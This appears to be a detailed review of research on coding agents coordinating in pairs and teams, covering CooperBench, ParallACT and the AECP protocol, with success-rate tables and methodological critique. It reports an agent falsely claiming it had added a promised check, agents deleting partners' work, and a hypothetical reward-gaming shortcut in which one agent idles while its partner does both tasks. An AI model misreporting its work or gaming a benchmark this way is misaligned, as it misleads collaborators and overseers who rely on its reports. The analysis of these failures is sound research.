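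Meiklejohn also connects the notebook to the CALM theorem from distributed computing. By this theorem, programs can reach consistent results without coordinating if and only if new information never forces them to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Adding search results to a notebook meets this condition, but planning a trip doesn't. In one of Ou and colleagues' examples, the only restaurant with vegetarian food puts the trip over budget, so the team has to go back and find a cheaper flight.

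To allow for this, Ou and colleagues added an orchestrator, an agent that decides which expert speaks next and can return to an earlier one. Adding it to the version with the notebook raised the final success rate from 5.00% to 6.25% with GPT-4o and from 15% to 25% with Claude Sonnet 4. Meiklejohn concludes that the notebook contributes more than the orchestrator, but the study compared versions with and without the notebook only for GPT-4o. A later system, *ATLAS*, reached 44.4% on TravelPlanner by managing constraints explicitly, criticizing its own plans and searching again when needed.

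A written record doesn't always work better than conversation, though. The message board in He and colleagues' study did worse than debate. The notebook contained search results, while the board also included the agents' opinions about what the facts meant.

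## Two coding agents with a chat channel: CooperBench

Agents writing code for the same program have to make their pieces fit together, whereas agents planning a trip can do most of the task by pooling facts. CooperBench (Khatua et al.) tests whether two coding agents can coordinate this way when their only connection is a chat channel. Pairs solved far fewer tasks than single agents, and they did no better with the channel than without it.

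### How a task works

CooperBench has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each has to add a different feature. One task uses Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. Jinja can group a list of users by city. Agent 1 has to add a setting for whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and Agent 2 a setting that reverses the order of the groups. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature.

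The features are small, and the researchers' own solutions changed an average of 52 lines. Khatua and colleagues also wrote a combined solution for every set of features to confirm that one program could contain them all. In 77% of tasks, though, the separate solutions for the two features conflict when combined.

An attempt has four stages:

1. Each agent edits its own copy of the code and cannot see its partner's copy.
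2. Either agent can send a free-form message at any time. An agent can take up to 100 actions.
3. When both have finished, software merges the two sets of changes. It starts with Git, the standard tool for tracking and combining versions of code. If the result doesn't work, it tries keeping both agents' lines wherever they clash, and finally has a small model tidy up the remaining clashes.
4. The software runs the tests for both features on the merged code. The pair succeeds only if the code passes all of them.

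The prompt tells each agent about its partner and the merge, and asks it to share its approach early with exact line numbers. In that respect, the task is easier than it is for the agents Mediratta and colleagues study, which may not know about each other.

### One agent against two

In the solo condition, a single agent adds both features.

| Model | Tasks solved alone | Tasks solved as a pair | Drop relative to solo |
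|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report that the two leading models succeed about 25% of the time in pairs, roughly half their solo rate. They also report an average loss of 30%, which looks too low, since the combined counts for the five models fall by 46%. MiniMax-M2 lost the most, although it was much better at coding than either Qwen model.

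The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. The researchers suggest that easy tasks leave agents more effort for coordination. They measured difficulty by how often the models solved a task alone, which accounts for part of the pattern. If single agents almost never solve a task, a pair cannot do much worse.

On a subset of 46 tasks, which were much easier than average, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each extra agent presumably added a feature to get right, which alone would lower success. If each feature worked 83% of the time, independently of the others, two would both work in 69% of attempts, three in 57% and four in 47%. The measured fall is steeper, so coordination probably did get harder, but without single-agent scores for the larger jobs we can't tell by how much.

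Khatua and colleagues contrast this with human teams, which usually gain from extra members. But they didn't test human programmers, and two people who could never look at each other's code might struggle too.

### What removing the channel changed

The researchers then removed the message tool. The table shows the percentage of tasks that pairs solved, first with only Git's ordinary merge and then after all the merging steps.

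| Model | Git only, no messages | Git only, with messages | All steps, no messages | All steps, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 6.9 | 6.8 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

After all the merging steps, messages made no statistically significant difference to any model. With 652 tasks, the result doesn't rule out a true benefit of up to about five points for GPT-5, but it does rule out a large one. The agents spent as much as 20% of their steps on messages, which were split about evenly between plans, questions and updates.

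The messages did reduce merge conflicts for four of the five models, and with Git's ordinary merge they raised GPT-5's success rate by 6.5 points. That advantage disappeared once the merging software also tried keeping both agents' lines, because this rescued many attempts by pairs without chat. A team with more basic merging tools could therefore benefit more from a chat channel than the final scores suggest.

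### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

Khatua and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing *spatial* coordination (agreeing on who edits which lines) from *semantic* coordination (agreeing on what the code should do). The agents talked mostly about lines. This prevents merge conflicts, but changes in different places can still be incompatible. A later benchmark, *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026), tests specifically for code that merges cleanly but then behaves incorrectly.

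The two Jinja agents exchanged 10 messages totaling more than 3,000 words. They agreed which lines Agent 1 would edit (1161–1230) and where Agent 2 would insert its setting. Both settings were parameters of the same function, so Agent 2 included both in its version to avoid a conflict. Agent 2 then reported that `case_sensitive` was `True` by default. The correct default was `False`, which makes Jinja ignore case unless the user says otherwise. Neither agent corrected the error, and the task failed.

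According to the CooperBench paper, one message stating the default and asking the partner to use exactly that value would have prevented the failure. But the paper also reports that Agent 1 had already mentioned that the default should be `False`. One of the agents also needed to compare its partner's value with its own, and neither did. With a message format that included a field for default values, even simple software could easily have spotted the mismatch.

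Agents can also fail when they talk about the right subject. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) gave eight agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 one step each of an eight-step calculation. The agents had to agree whether to round after every step or only at the end. The choice affects the result: three charges of $1.004 come to $3.00 if each is rounded first and $3.01 if only the total is. The teams discussed rounding in all ten runs but never agreed, and every run failed. The question fell between two agents' steps, so no agent was responsible for deciding it.

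### Messages that went with fewer conflicts

CooperBench runs that included a plan in the first turn ended in a merge conflict 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other runs. Runs without conflicts also had more plans per question (2.04 against 1.31) and more mentions of specific line numbers (32.6 against 22.5).

This correlation might suggest, but doesn't prove, that a protocol should require a plan before anyone edits. The prompt told every agent to share its approach early, so the comparison is largely between agents that followed this instruction and agents that didn't. An agent that follows one instruction may be better at following others, such as staying within its own lines. Some models may also both plan earlier and clash less for unrelated reasons.

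Khatua and colleagues checked whether easier tasks explained the pattern, and it held at seven of eight difficulty levels. This check accounts for differences between tasks but not between agents. They regard frequent questions as a symptom of a pair in trouble, and an early plan could equally be a symptom of a pair doing well.

The outcome measured here is also conflicts, and the test without messages showed that fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean more working code. A better experiment would pick half of the pairs at random, block them from editing until both agents had sent a plan, and compare their success rate with that of the other half.

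### Three causes of failure

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read through 50 failed attempts and sorted the causes into three groups.

*Expectation* failures, in which agents ignored plans, were the largest group, at 42%. In one attempt, Agent A said it would edit `prompts.py` and call a function that Agent B was writing. Agent B said exactly where its code would go. Agent A then wrote its part as if Agent B's code would not exist, and the merge failed.

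*Commitment* failures, or broken promises, made up 32%. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. The other agent couldn't see the file and had relied on the report.

The remaining 26% were failures of *communication*. One agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer. Both agents carried on with assumptions that might not match.

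These shares are 21, 16 and 13 of 50 attempts, so a larger sample could easily change the order. Still, 37 of the 50 were expectation or commitment failures, which more messages are unlikely to prevent. This helps explain why the chat channel made so little difference.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the expectation failures. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, because users may try to mislead them. Since each agent works on its own copy of the code, it can't verify anything its partner reports, so it may discount true reports too. This is only a hypothesis, and in the case of the missing check, the partner did the opposite and believed a false report.

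### Newer models and shared code

The models in the original study date from 2025. The CooperBench project (2026) has since tested GPT-5.5 on the full set of tasks, and its *team harness ablation report* compares more arrangements on 50 of them.

| Arrangement | Solved, 50 tasks | Solved, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 26% | – |
| One agent | 48% | 56% |
| Two agents, messages and shared Git | 56% | 51% |
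| A lead and a member, with a shared task list and scratchpad | 62% | 61% |
| The same team without typed message commands | 70% | 62% |

When two agents could only exchange messages, GPT-5.5 lost 46% of its solo success rate, about as much as GPT-5 had. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test in which Claude Opus 4.6 lost half, solving 26 of 47 tasks alone and 13 as an ordinary pair. Newer models may do better, but so far better coding ability has not closed the gap between working alone and working in pairs.

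Giving the agents access to each other's code helped much more. With shared Git, they could fetch their partner's changes while they worked, and success on the 50 tasks more than doubled. On the full benchmark, pairs with shared Git still did slightly worse than a single agent. In about a third of these pairs, both agents ended up with identical code, often because they had copied each other's version and lost one of the features.

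The lead-and-member team beat the single agent. Its lead combines both agents' work and reruns the tests before submitting. Removing the scratchpad, which the agents used to share code, cut the number of tasks solved from 31 to 15, and removing the task list cut it to 20.

Removing the message protocol did not hurt performance. According to a companion report by CooperBench (2026), the protocol consisted of typed commands for making and answering requests, and random variation is about 7 points. The rise from 62% to 70% without the protocol is therefore weak evidence that the commands did harm. On the full benchmark, the difference was one point. Standardizing requests evidently did little for agents that could already share their code and had a lead to combine it.

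Du and colleagues judged 183 of CooperBench's 652 tasks to be flawed, mostly because the tests require something that the descriptions don't specify. In one case the description calls a setting `compress` and the test calls it `compression`. These flaws lowered all the scores but didn't create the gap between working alone and working in pairs. Without the flawed tasks, GPT-5.5 still solves 66.3% alone and 59.1% as a pair with shared Git.

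### Do protocols hide a lack of social skill?

Khatua and colleagues argue that protocols imposed from outside "mask rather than solve" the coordination problem. They cite earlier studies in which teams often failed despite such scaffolding. In their view, the underlying problem is that the agents lack social intelligence, the ability to understand others and use language to get things done with them.

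Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, had expected agents that speak English to coordinate closely, but found that fluent language often hid failures, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026). In one exchange, an agent warned its partner that adding a certain piece of its code would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that piece. The partner's version was wrong but ended up in the merged program.

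The same researchers recommend "lightweight protocols for verifiable commitments", which are also a form of scaffolding. An agent might paste the exact first line of a function it has promised to write, name the place where its partner should insert code, or run an integration check before it declares the work safe.

The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. Someone who wants to know what a model can do unaided should test it without a protocol, because a protocol does some of the coordinating for it. A company that wants working code has less reason to care whether the coordination skill lies in the model or in the software around it. The model's lack of that skill would still matter where the protocol doesn't apply, for example when an agent has to work with a person or with an agent that follows different rules.

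CooperBench also provides some scaffolding, since its prompt tells agents to divide files by line number. Successful pairs sometimes built small protocols of their own. They confirmed with each other who would do what, reserved exact ranges of lines, or offered the partner a choice between two fully specified plans.

Two later experiments test checkable commitments more directly. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), two agents worked in sequence. The first wrote a runnable check for its feature, and the second had to keep it passing. On 14 tasks where the second agent had often broken the first agent's feature, this raised successes from 5 to 8. On 14 tasks without such breakages it made no real difference, with 8 successes instead of 9. When agents worked in parallel and each published a check, they solved only 3 of the first 14. The samples are small, but they suggest that a check helps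 with the failure it targets but doesn't make parallel work safe.

Du and colleagues built Relic, a system in which agents propose rules after repeated problems and software enforces the rules the group adopts. One rule requires a review and up-to-date test results whenever an agent changes how two pieces of code connect. Of 47 tasks, pairs using Relic solved 28 and ordinary pairs solved 13. Relic also adds peer review and a shared main version of the code, so the improvement can't be attributed to enforcement alone.

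A separate experiment on larger software projects isolates the effect of enforcement better. The agents could still write, adopt and read rules, but the software no longer enforced them, and the share of requirements that the finished programs fully met fell from 22.2% to 15.0%. The interface contracts that Xue and colleagues designed in response to failures like those in CooperBench also rely on enforcement.

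### Training agents to cooperate

The researchers told Stanford HAI that developers will have to train models to collaborate and that better prompting won't solve the problem. Their attempts to improve the prompt had brought only marginal gains.

Early work on such training uses small models. *CoRe-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train an agent that writes plans for other coding agents. The measured benefit of collaboration rose during training for all three models tested. *CollabBench* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to cooperate in games with simulated teammates that had different personalities. Neither setup has two agents editing the same code at once, so it is unclear whether such training would stop agents from breaking their promises as they did in CooperBench.

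Rewarding agents for success on CooperBench might not teach them to work in parallel. A pair can divide the work however it likes, and the tests check only the merged code. One agent could send its partner the description of its feature and then do nothing while the partner built both features. The pair would then score about as well as a single agent.

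## Two coding agents with separate instructions: ParallACT

The agents in CooperBench knew they had a partner. But in a large company, two programmers may each give a job to their own coding agent without knowing about the other's request, and the agents then change the same program at the same time. Mediratta and colleagues built a benchmark called ParallACT for this situation.

In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each normally sees only its own developer's request. The pair succeeds only if the combined code does what both developers wanted. One agent with both requests does better. But the researchers argue that with thousands of developers, collecting every request in one place would slow everyone down, and a failure there would stop all the work.

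### Complementary and contradictory tasks

In a *complementary* task, the two changes have to fit together, and neither achieves the result alone. One example uses Vuls, a program that checks devices against databases of known security flaws. Developer A wants Vuls to recognize FortiSwitch network switches and give them a hardware label. Developer B wants it to choose software labels based on the hardware label. A's change alone would leave the switch's software with the wrong label, and B's alone would add no software label because Vuls wouldn't recognize the switch. The code B's agent writes has to look for the exact label that A's agent chose.

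In a *contradictory* task, both requests require changes to the same piece of code. For example, Ansible, a tool for managing servers, has a function that checks whether a name is valid. Developer A wants stricter rules that reject accented letters and reserved words such as `True`. Developer B wants an option to accept dotted names, such as `foo.bar`, as long as each part is valid. A's reference solution replaces the body of the function, while B's adds a few lines to the old body. Software can't merge these two edits automatically, but a programmer who knows both requests can easily write a version that has B's option and applies A's rules to each part of a dotted name.

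The name "contradictory" is therefore slightly misleading, because only the edits conflict. Every task in ParallACT has a solution that would satisfy both developers. The benchmark leaves out cases where the developers want incompatible things and a person would have to choose between them.

### How the researchers checked the tasks

ParallACT has 85 contradictory and 70 complementary tasks from 11 open-source projects. Request A always comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming jobs. The researchers wrote request B for 27 tasks and had GPT-5.6 Sol write it for the other 128.

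Software then checked each task by running its tests on different combinations of the reference solutions. A contradictory task had to meet these conditions:

- The original code fails both developers' tests.
- Each reference solution passes its own developer's tests.
- The two solutions fail the combined tests, both when software applies one after the other and when Git merges them.
- A reconciled solution, written with both requests in view, passes the combined tests.

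For a complementary task, each solution had to fail a joint test on its own, and the two combined had to pass it. GPT-5.6 Sol had two chances to repair a faulty task before the researchers discarded it. The model also screened out pairs of requests that read like two halves of one job, or in which one request revealed the other. The researchers reviewed the remaining tasks by hand.

These conditions make the two kinds of task unequally difficult. Two agents that each happened to write the reference solution would pass a complementary task without coordinating, but would fail a contradictory one.

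### The results

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The other models in the study, GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and DeepSeek V4 Flash, are open-weight and attempted all 155 tasks. Each of these three ran in two harnesses, making six configurations.

After both agents finished, software tried to combine their work using nearly the same three methods as CooperBench, including the small model that tidies up conflicts. The pair passed if any method produced working code. Each table cell gives the contradictory result first and the complementary result second. Cost is the number of tokens, weighted roughly by price, relative to the total for one agent given both requests.

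| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, solved (%) | Opus 4.8, cost | Open-weight average, solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 / 86 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 60 / 72 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16 / 57 | 1.17 / 1.14 | 19 / 53 |
| In parallel, aware of each other | 26 / 60 | 1.14 / 1.21 | 19 / 58 |
| Free messaging | 20 / 63 | 1.42 / 1.43 | 24 / 66 |
| Required checkpoints | 22 / 71 | 1.63 / 1.43 | 27 / 64 |
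| Required checkpoints, with inboxes | 32 / 77 | 2.23 / 1.39 | 28 / 64 |
| Messaging, with the partner's request supplied | 56 / 83 | 2.74 / 1.31 | 48 / 71 |
| One after the other | 54 / 77 | 1.18 / 1.12 | 60 / 71 |

For Opus 4.8, the drop from one agent to two unaware agents is statistically significant on both kinds of task (*p* < 0.001 and *p* = 0.02). All six open-weight configurations also scored lower with two unaware agents. Their averages aren't directly comparable with the Opus figures, because the 70 tasks Opus did not attempt were harder. On the tasks all the models attempted, the open-weight configurations averaged 72% and 78% with both requests.

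Many of the other differences are small. With 50 contradictory tasks, each task is worth two percentage points. The researchers compared arrangements with McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one arrangement solved and the other failed. For example, agents with checkpoints and inboxes solved 16 contradictory tasks, and unaware agents solved 8. The reported *p* of 0.039 implies that only the agents with checkpoints solved ten of the tasks, and only the unaware agents solved two. Twelve tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time.

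### Correct halves that do not combine

Each agent usually handled its own request. In the unaware condition, A's agent passed its own tests in 68% of contradictory tasks, B's agent in 92%, and at least one of them in 98%. Both therefore passed in 62% of tasks (68 + 92 − 98), or 31 of 50, but the combined code worked in only 8. A single agent given both requests solved 31.

In a further experiment, the researchers let each agent run its own developer's tests without limit. Both agents then passed their tests in 98% of contradictory tasks, but their combined code worked in only 38%. A single agent that could run all the tests reached 98%. The averages for open-weight models were similar, at 32% for the combined code and 96% for the single agent.

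Mediratta and colleagues also read every failed Opus run in the single-agent and parallel conditions. Ordinary coding mistakes, such as putting logic in the wrong function, accounted for 92% of the single agent's failures. In 58% of the parallel failures on contradictory tasks, both halves were correct but no merging method could combine them, and nearly all of these failures produced a Git conflict.

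On complementary tasks, the most common failure was harder to spot. In 53% of cases the code merged without trouble, but the two halves did not match in a name, the shape of the data or a function's signature (the inputs it takes). One function might return a list while the code that calls it expects a dictionary. Chacón Sartori deliberately built this clash into an experiment, whereas here agents produced similar mismatches unprompted.

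Better merging might save some of the correct halves. The small merging model raised the unaware agents' success on contradictory tasks from 14% to 16% for Opus and from 9% to 19% for the open-weight models. The researchers conclude that repairing the work afterward closes little of the gap. However, the merging model has only half a billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence of what a strong model could do if given both sets of changes.

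### Awareness, a channel and required checkpoints

Each parallel condition adds something to the one before, so comparing neighboring rows of the table shows roughly what each addition was worth.

**Awareness.** The prompt for aware agents adds that another agent is working in the same code on a related request. On contradictory tasks, Opus went from 8 to 13, which could be chance (*p* = 0.18), and the open-weight average didn't change. On complementary tasks, the open-weight average rose by five points. Awareness did help in the FortiSwitch task. B's agent had written its own code for recognizing the switch when it didn't know about A's agent, and that code clashed with A's. Once each agent knew about the other, the combined code worked. But aware agents still have to guess what the other will change.

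Agents with free messaging could also send and read notes at any time. For Opus, this made no detectable difference compared with awareness alone. The open-weight models gained five points on contradictory tasks and eight on complementary ones. Those gains are clear in the pooled results from all six configurations, but only one or two configurations show them separately. Pooling also counts the same tasks six times, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Messaging raised Opus's token use by about a fifth to a quarter over awareness alone. As in CooperBench, a chat channel alone did little to improve success.

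**Required order of exchange.** Under the checkpoint prompt, agents must send their plan and read their partner's before starting, exchange messages after every significant change, and confirm their assumptions before finishing. The share of runs in which both agents agreed on specific names, data formats or a division of the work rose from 46% with free messaging to 72% with checkpoints on contradictory tasks, and from 57% to 90% on complementary tasks. But success barely changed on contradictory tasks, and no difference between the two conditions was statistically significant.

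The transcripts help explain why the agreements achieved so little. Of the contradictory runs with a concrete agreement, 61% still ended in a merge conflict. In some runs, the agents agreed on a design and then both edited the same function to implement it. Git compares lines of text, so two versions of the same design can conflict over a variable name or quotation mark style. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or one agent avoided the contested code.

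Agents in CooperBench often broke their promises. In ParallACT, the Opus agents often tried to keep theirs but failed, because they had agreed on what to build without agreeing on who would write it.

The agents were also only instructed to follow the checkpoints. No software enforced them, so these results don't show what an enforced order of exchange would achieve.

**Inboxes.** The first two channel conditions sent messages through a shared file. A further version gave each agent an inbox in Redis, a fast data store, with the same commands for sending and reading. Opus scored higher with inboxes than with the file, but the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.13 on contradictory tasks), and the open-weight models did equally well with either. The comparison with unaware agents (*p* = 0.039) is one of 18 the researchers ran on contradictory tasks, so it would be weak evidence by itself.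 But the open-weight models improved from 19% to 28% in the same comparison, which makes a small real benefit likely.

### Messages read too late

The Opus agents' messages in ParallACT were generally relevant, and 88% of contradictory conversations and 76% of complementary ones were about the code that the two tasks shared. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled the conversations and agreed with a researcher on 90% of a sample of 30. In CooperBench, by contrast, Khatua and colleagues had found many messages vague or inaccurate.

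Timing was a bigger problem. Most agents sent their first message before they edited anything, but recipients left about a third of all messages unread. They read only 21–23% before making their own first edit, and more than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. Agents had to run a command to see new messages, and they did this mainly at the start and end of their work.

A harness could fix part of this by inserting each message into the recipient's next prompt. CooperBench's harness already did this, and its pairs of agents got no measurable benefit from messaging, so delivering messages this way is probably not enough.

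*Passes Alone, Fails Together* tested whether a complete and timely message can prevent failures in merged code. An agent wrote code that used a function from Django, a framework for building websites, while a scripted change altered how that function worked. When GPT-5.5 had no information about the change, the merged code failed in 97% of runs. A short message describing the finished change prevented the failure in 82% of runs.

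That is a much larger benefit than messages brought in ParallACT, but the researchers generated the message from the actual change, so it was accurate and final. Early in its work, an agent can describe only a plan, which may change, and by the time it can describe finished code, its partner may have finished too.

### Supplying the partner's request

In another condition, each agent received its partner's request word for word, along with a message channel. On contradictory tasks, Opus pairs solved 56%, compared with 32% in the best ordinary messaging condition (*p* = 0.002). The average for open-weight models rose from 28% to 48%. On complementary tasks the gains were smaller, and for Opus they could be due to chance.

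Missing information therefore seems to explain a good part of the gap on contradictory tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, though, because any of several changes to the prompt could have contributed. The prompt told the agents to solve both problems together and warned them that both requests must hold after the merge. It also gave them a command that waits up to 90 seconds for a message, which may have reduced the timing problem.

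Even with this help, pairs didn't always match a single agent. On contradictory tasks, Opus pairs scored 56% against 62% for a single agent, a difference that could be due to chance. For the open-weight models the gap was 12 points, and three of the six configurations showed a significant gap when tested separately.

The agents reached different agreements when they knew both requests. They assigned the contested code to one agent in 85% of contradictory conversations, and merge conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an assigned owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one, but only about seven runs had no owner.

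In 15% of runs, one agent wrote both changes while the other withdrew. CooperBench allows this too, but the shortcut can't work for a whole company, because one agent would end up with everyone's requests.

The researchers also gave both requests to an orchestrator, an agent that had to hand the coding to two subagents. With Opus, this setup solved 58% of contradictory tasks and 77% of complementary ones, not significantly less than one agent working alone. The open-weight models lost 13 to 14 points, so dividing the work could still lower the success rate even when one agent saw both requests.

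### Working in turn

Among the arrangements that didn't require anyone to share requests, the simplest was the most successful. A's agent finished its work, and B's agent then started from the changed code. Opus solved 54% of contradictory tasks this way, more than three times as many as unaware agents working in parallel, using about the same number of tokens. On these tasks, the open-weight models did as well with two agents working in turn as with a single agent that had both requests.

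Taking turns deals with all three things a team can lack. The second agent gets its information from the code itself, which it can hardly avoid reading because it has to edit it. The first agent has already settled the conventions by choosing the names and data formats. Follow-through isn't an issue because the second agent relies on finished work rather than a promise. There are also no separate versions to merge. In the Ansible task, B's agent found A's stricter function in place and added its own option to it. Opus solved that task in every version of turn-taking but in none of the parallel conditions, even those that supplied the partner's request.

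The order of the turns can matter. When B's agent went first, the open-weight average on contradictory tasks fell from 60% to 46%. With two turns per agent, Opus solved 50% of contradictory tasks and 80% of complementary ones, neither significantly different from a single handoff. The cost rose to 1.88 times that of a single agent on contradictory tasks and 1.49 times on complementary ones.

One agent sometimes deletes much of the other's work. A handoff counts as an *overwrite* if the receiving agent removes at least half of the lines its predecessor just added. Overwrites occurred in 23% of handoffs on contradictory tasks and 5% on complementary ones. In runs where each agent had one turn, the first developer's request survived 37% of the time when there was an overwrite and 73% of the time when there wasn't.

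Agents overwrote each other's work more often when they could see the edit history, although Mediratta and colleagues had expected them to preserve more of it. Overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of handoffs. In runs with several turns, the share in which an agent restored lines that its partner had removed rose from 15% to 39%.

According to the transcripts, agents with the history often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own request and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same lines as part of the existing program and built on them. The history showed an agent that somebody else had made the edits, but not what that developer had asked for. It also made old versions easy to restore.

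### Why turn-taking does not scale

The token counts leave out waiting time. If each job takes 20 minutes, 100 agents finish in 20 minutes working in parallel but need more than 33 hours working one after another.

Partial queues can also be slow. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in which agents claimed tasks in a shared file, using locks so that no two could take the same one. Some agents held their locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Cursor later had hundreds of agents work on one program by having planner agents assign the tasks. That works when everyone shares a goal, but ParallACT's developers have no common planner.

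Still, only agents whose changes affect each other need to take turns. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, tried to merge 716 pairs of changes that coding agents had submitted to public projects and that were open at the same time. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same coding product and in 41.7% of pairs from different products, such as Codex and Cursor. By that measure, most pairs could have gone ahead in parallel, but it is hard to know in advance which pairs will conflict.

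Two kinds of remedy are meant to avoid making all work wait in a queue. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) uses a scheduler that makes work wait only if it depends on other work. Xue and colleagues use software to check finished code against recorded agreements.

### How far the results carry

ParallACT can't show how often developers will run into these problems, because the researchers chose every task for its conflict or dependency. Other estimates differ widely. Xu's figures are probably a lower bound, since code that Git merges cleanly can still fail. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, only one of 834 runs on pairs of real Django changes failed because of the combination. But people had already reviewed and accepted those changes, and may have fixed incompatibilities in the process. The selection also excluded any pair that conflicted in Git.

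ParallACT also has only two agents per task. A third agent would add two more pairs that might conflict, and a failure could depend on all three changes at once. Real developers can talk to each other or look at each other's pending changes before merging. The benchmark also doesn't include an obvious compromise, in which both agents start at once and the slower one revises its work to fit the faster one's finished code.

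The strongest model in the study is no longer Anthropic's newest. Quartz (2026) reported the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page lists two later versions. A newer model might read its messages sooner or agree on an owner without prompting. Better coding alone would help less, because agents that passed all their own tests still produced combined code that failed in most contradictory tasks.

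## Agreements checked by software: AECP

ParallACT's agents often left messages unread, or agreed on a design and still wrote code that wouldn't combine. The Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol (AECP), which Xue and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids relying on agents to read messages and honor them. Coding agents fill in records, which the harness acts on, and can't send each other messages.

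AECP's design is based on a count of wasted work in teams that used free-form messages. The researchers had a model label every step in the teams' transcripts from 104 programming tasks. By the model's labels, 27% of the tokens went to finding out things a teammate already knew, and 22% to rewriting code after agents had made incompatible decisions. The researchers checked 50 of the flagged steps by hand and agreed with the model on all of them, but this check couldn't reveal waste the model had missed.

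AECP has one kind of record for each problem. A *Knowledge Artifact* stores something an agent has learned, and a *Contract Artifact* stores an interface contract.

### One function from declaration to revision

The agents must build a whole Python program from a written description, starting with an empty folder. A leader agent divides the program into modules, notes which ones depend on which, and gives each module to one worker. The workers then write their modules at the same time in a shared workspace.

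In an extended version of one of the researchers' examples, Worker A is responsible for `users.py`, which will contain a function called `getUserProfile`. Worker B is writing a page that greets customers and needs that function.

1. Worker A publishes a Contract Artifact. It declares that `users.py` has a function named `getUserProfile` with one input, `user_id`.
2. The harness creates a *stub*, a placeholder with the declared name and input but no working code, in the place where the finished function will go. Worker B can import it and start on the page. Any call to the stub stops with an error, so nobody can mistake it for the real function.
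3. Worker B registers as a user of `getUserProfile`.
4. Worker A writes the function and notices that it returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", when a customer doesn't exist. Worker A publishes this as a Knowledge Artifact.
5. Worker B opens `users.py`. The harness adds the finding to the text it returns, and Worker B changes the page to handle missing customers.
6. Worker A submits the module but has named the input `id`. The harness compares the code with the contract and rejects the submission. Worker A can either correct the code or revise the contract.
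7. Worker A later adds a second input, `region`, and revises the contract. The harness notifies Worker B, which can't finish its task until it has read the new version and registered again.

The Knowledge Artifact from step 4 has four parts:

| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Claim | `getUserProfile` returns `None` for a customer who doesn't exist |
| Scope | `getUserProfile`, in `users.py` |
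| Test | Look up a made-up customer and check that the result is `None` |
| Test state | Passed |

The test is optional. If the test shows that the claim is false, the harness does not publish the finding. The harness publishes a finding with the label "unchecked" if it has no test or if the test can't run, perhaps because a package is missing. A worker can later flag a claim as doubtful, and the harness then reruns the test and withdraws the claim if the test fails.

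A finding's scope determines who receives it and when. AECP attaches findings to files as an agent opens them, so the agent doesn't have to check for messages. To avoid overloading the agent, the harness adds at most five findings at a time, cuts each to 280 characters, and skips those the agent has already seen. It also forwards new findings to workers on related modules.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness made about 42 such deliveries per task on one benchmark. A model that read the transcripts judged that recipients used 36% of the findings. Findings that had passed a test made up 71% of those delivered and 88% of those used. Passing a test may make workers more likely to use a finding, or the findings that are easy to test may be the most concrete ones.

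### What the contract check can catch

The harness checks a module without running it. For each declared property, such as the names of a function's inputs, it returns a pass, a fail or no decision. It rejects the module only if a property fails. It often reaches no decision when a function returns a value that another function built, because it can't determine the value's structure. It leaves that property to the workers' own tests. In the runs with Opus 4.6, the harness rejected 16% of submissions.

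The checker ignores default values. The two Jinja agents in CooperBench failed because of a wrong default, and code with that mistake would pass AECP's check. A Knowledge Artifact could record the correct default, but the other agent would still have to act on it.

Similarly, when a contract is revised, the harness can make Worker B read the new version but leaves it to Worker B to change the greeting page.

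### Results against one agent and two other teams

Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on three benchmarks, with a total of 172 programs to build. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. Every team had three workers with the same plan and division of modules. The score is the average share of hidden tests that a finished program passes, so 0.5 means programs pass half their tests on average, not that half the programs work.

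| Arrangement | Average score, all models and benchmarks | Opus 4.8 on NL2Repo: score | Minutes | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.471 | 0.65 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| Team with free-form messages | about 0.41 | 0.51 | 19.9 | 6.9 |
| Team with a central integrator | about 0.48 | 0.66 | 29.2 | 10.5 |
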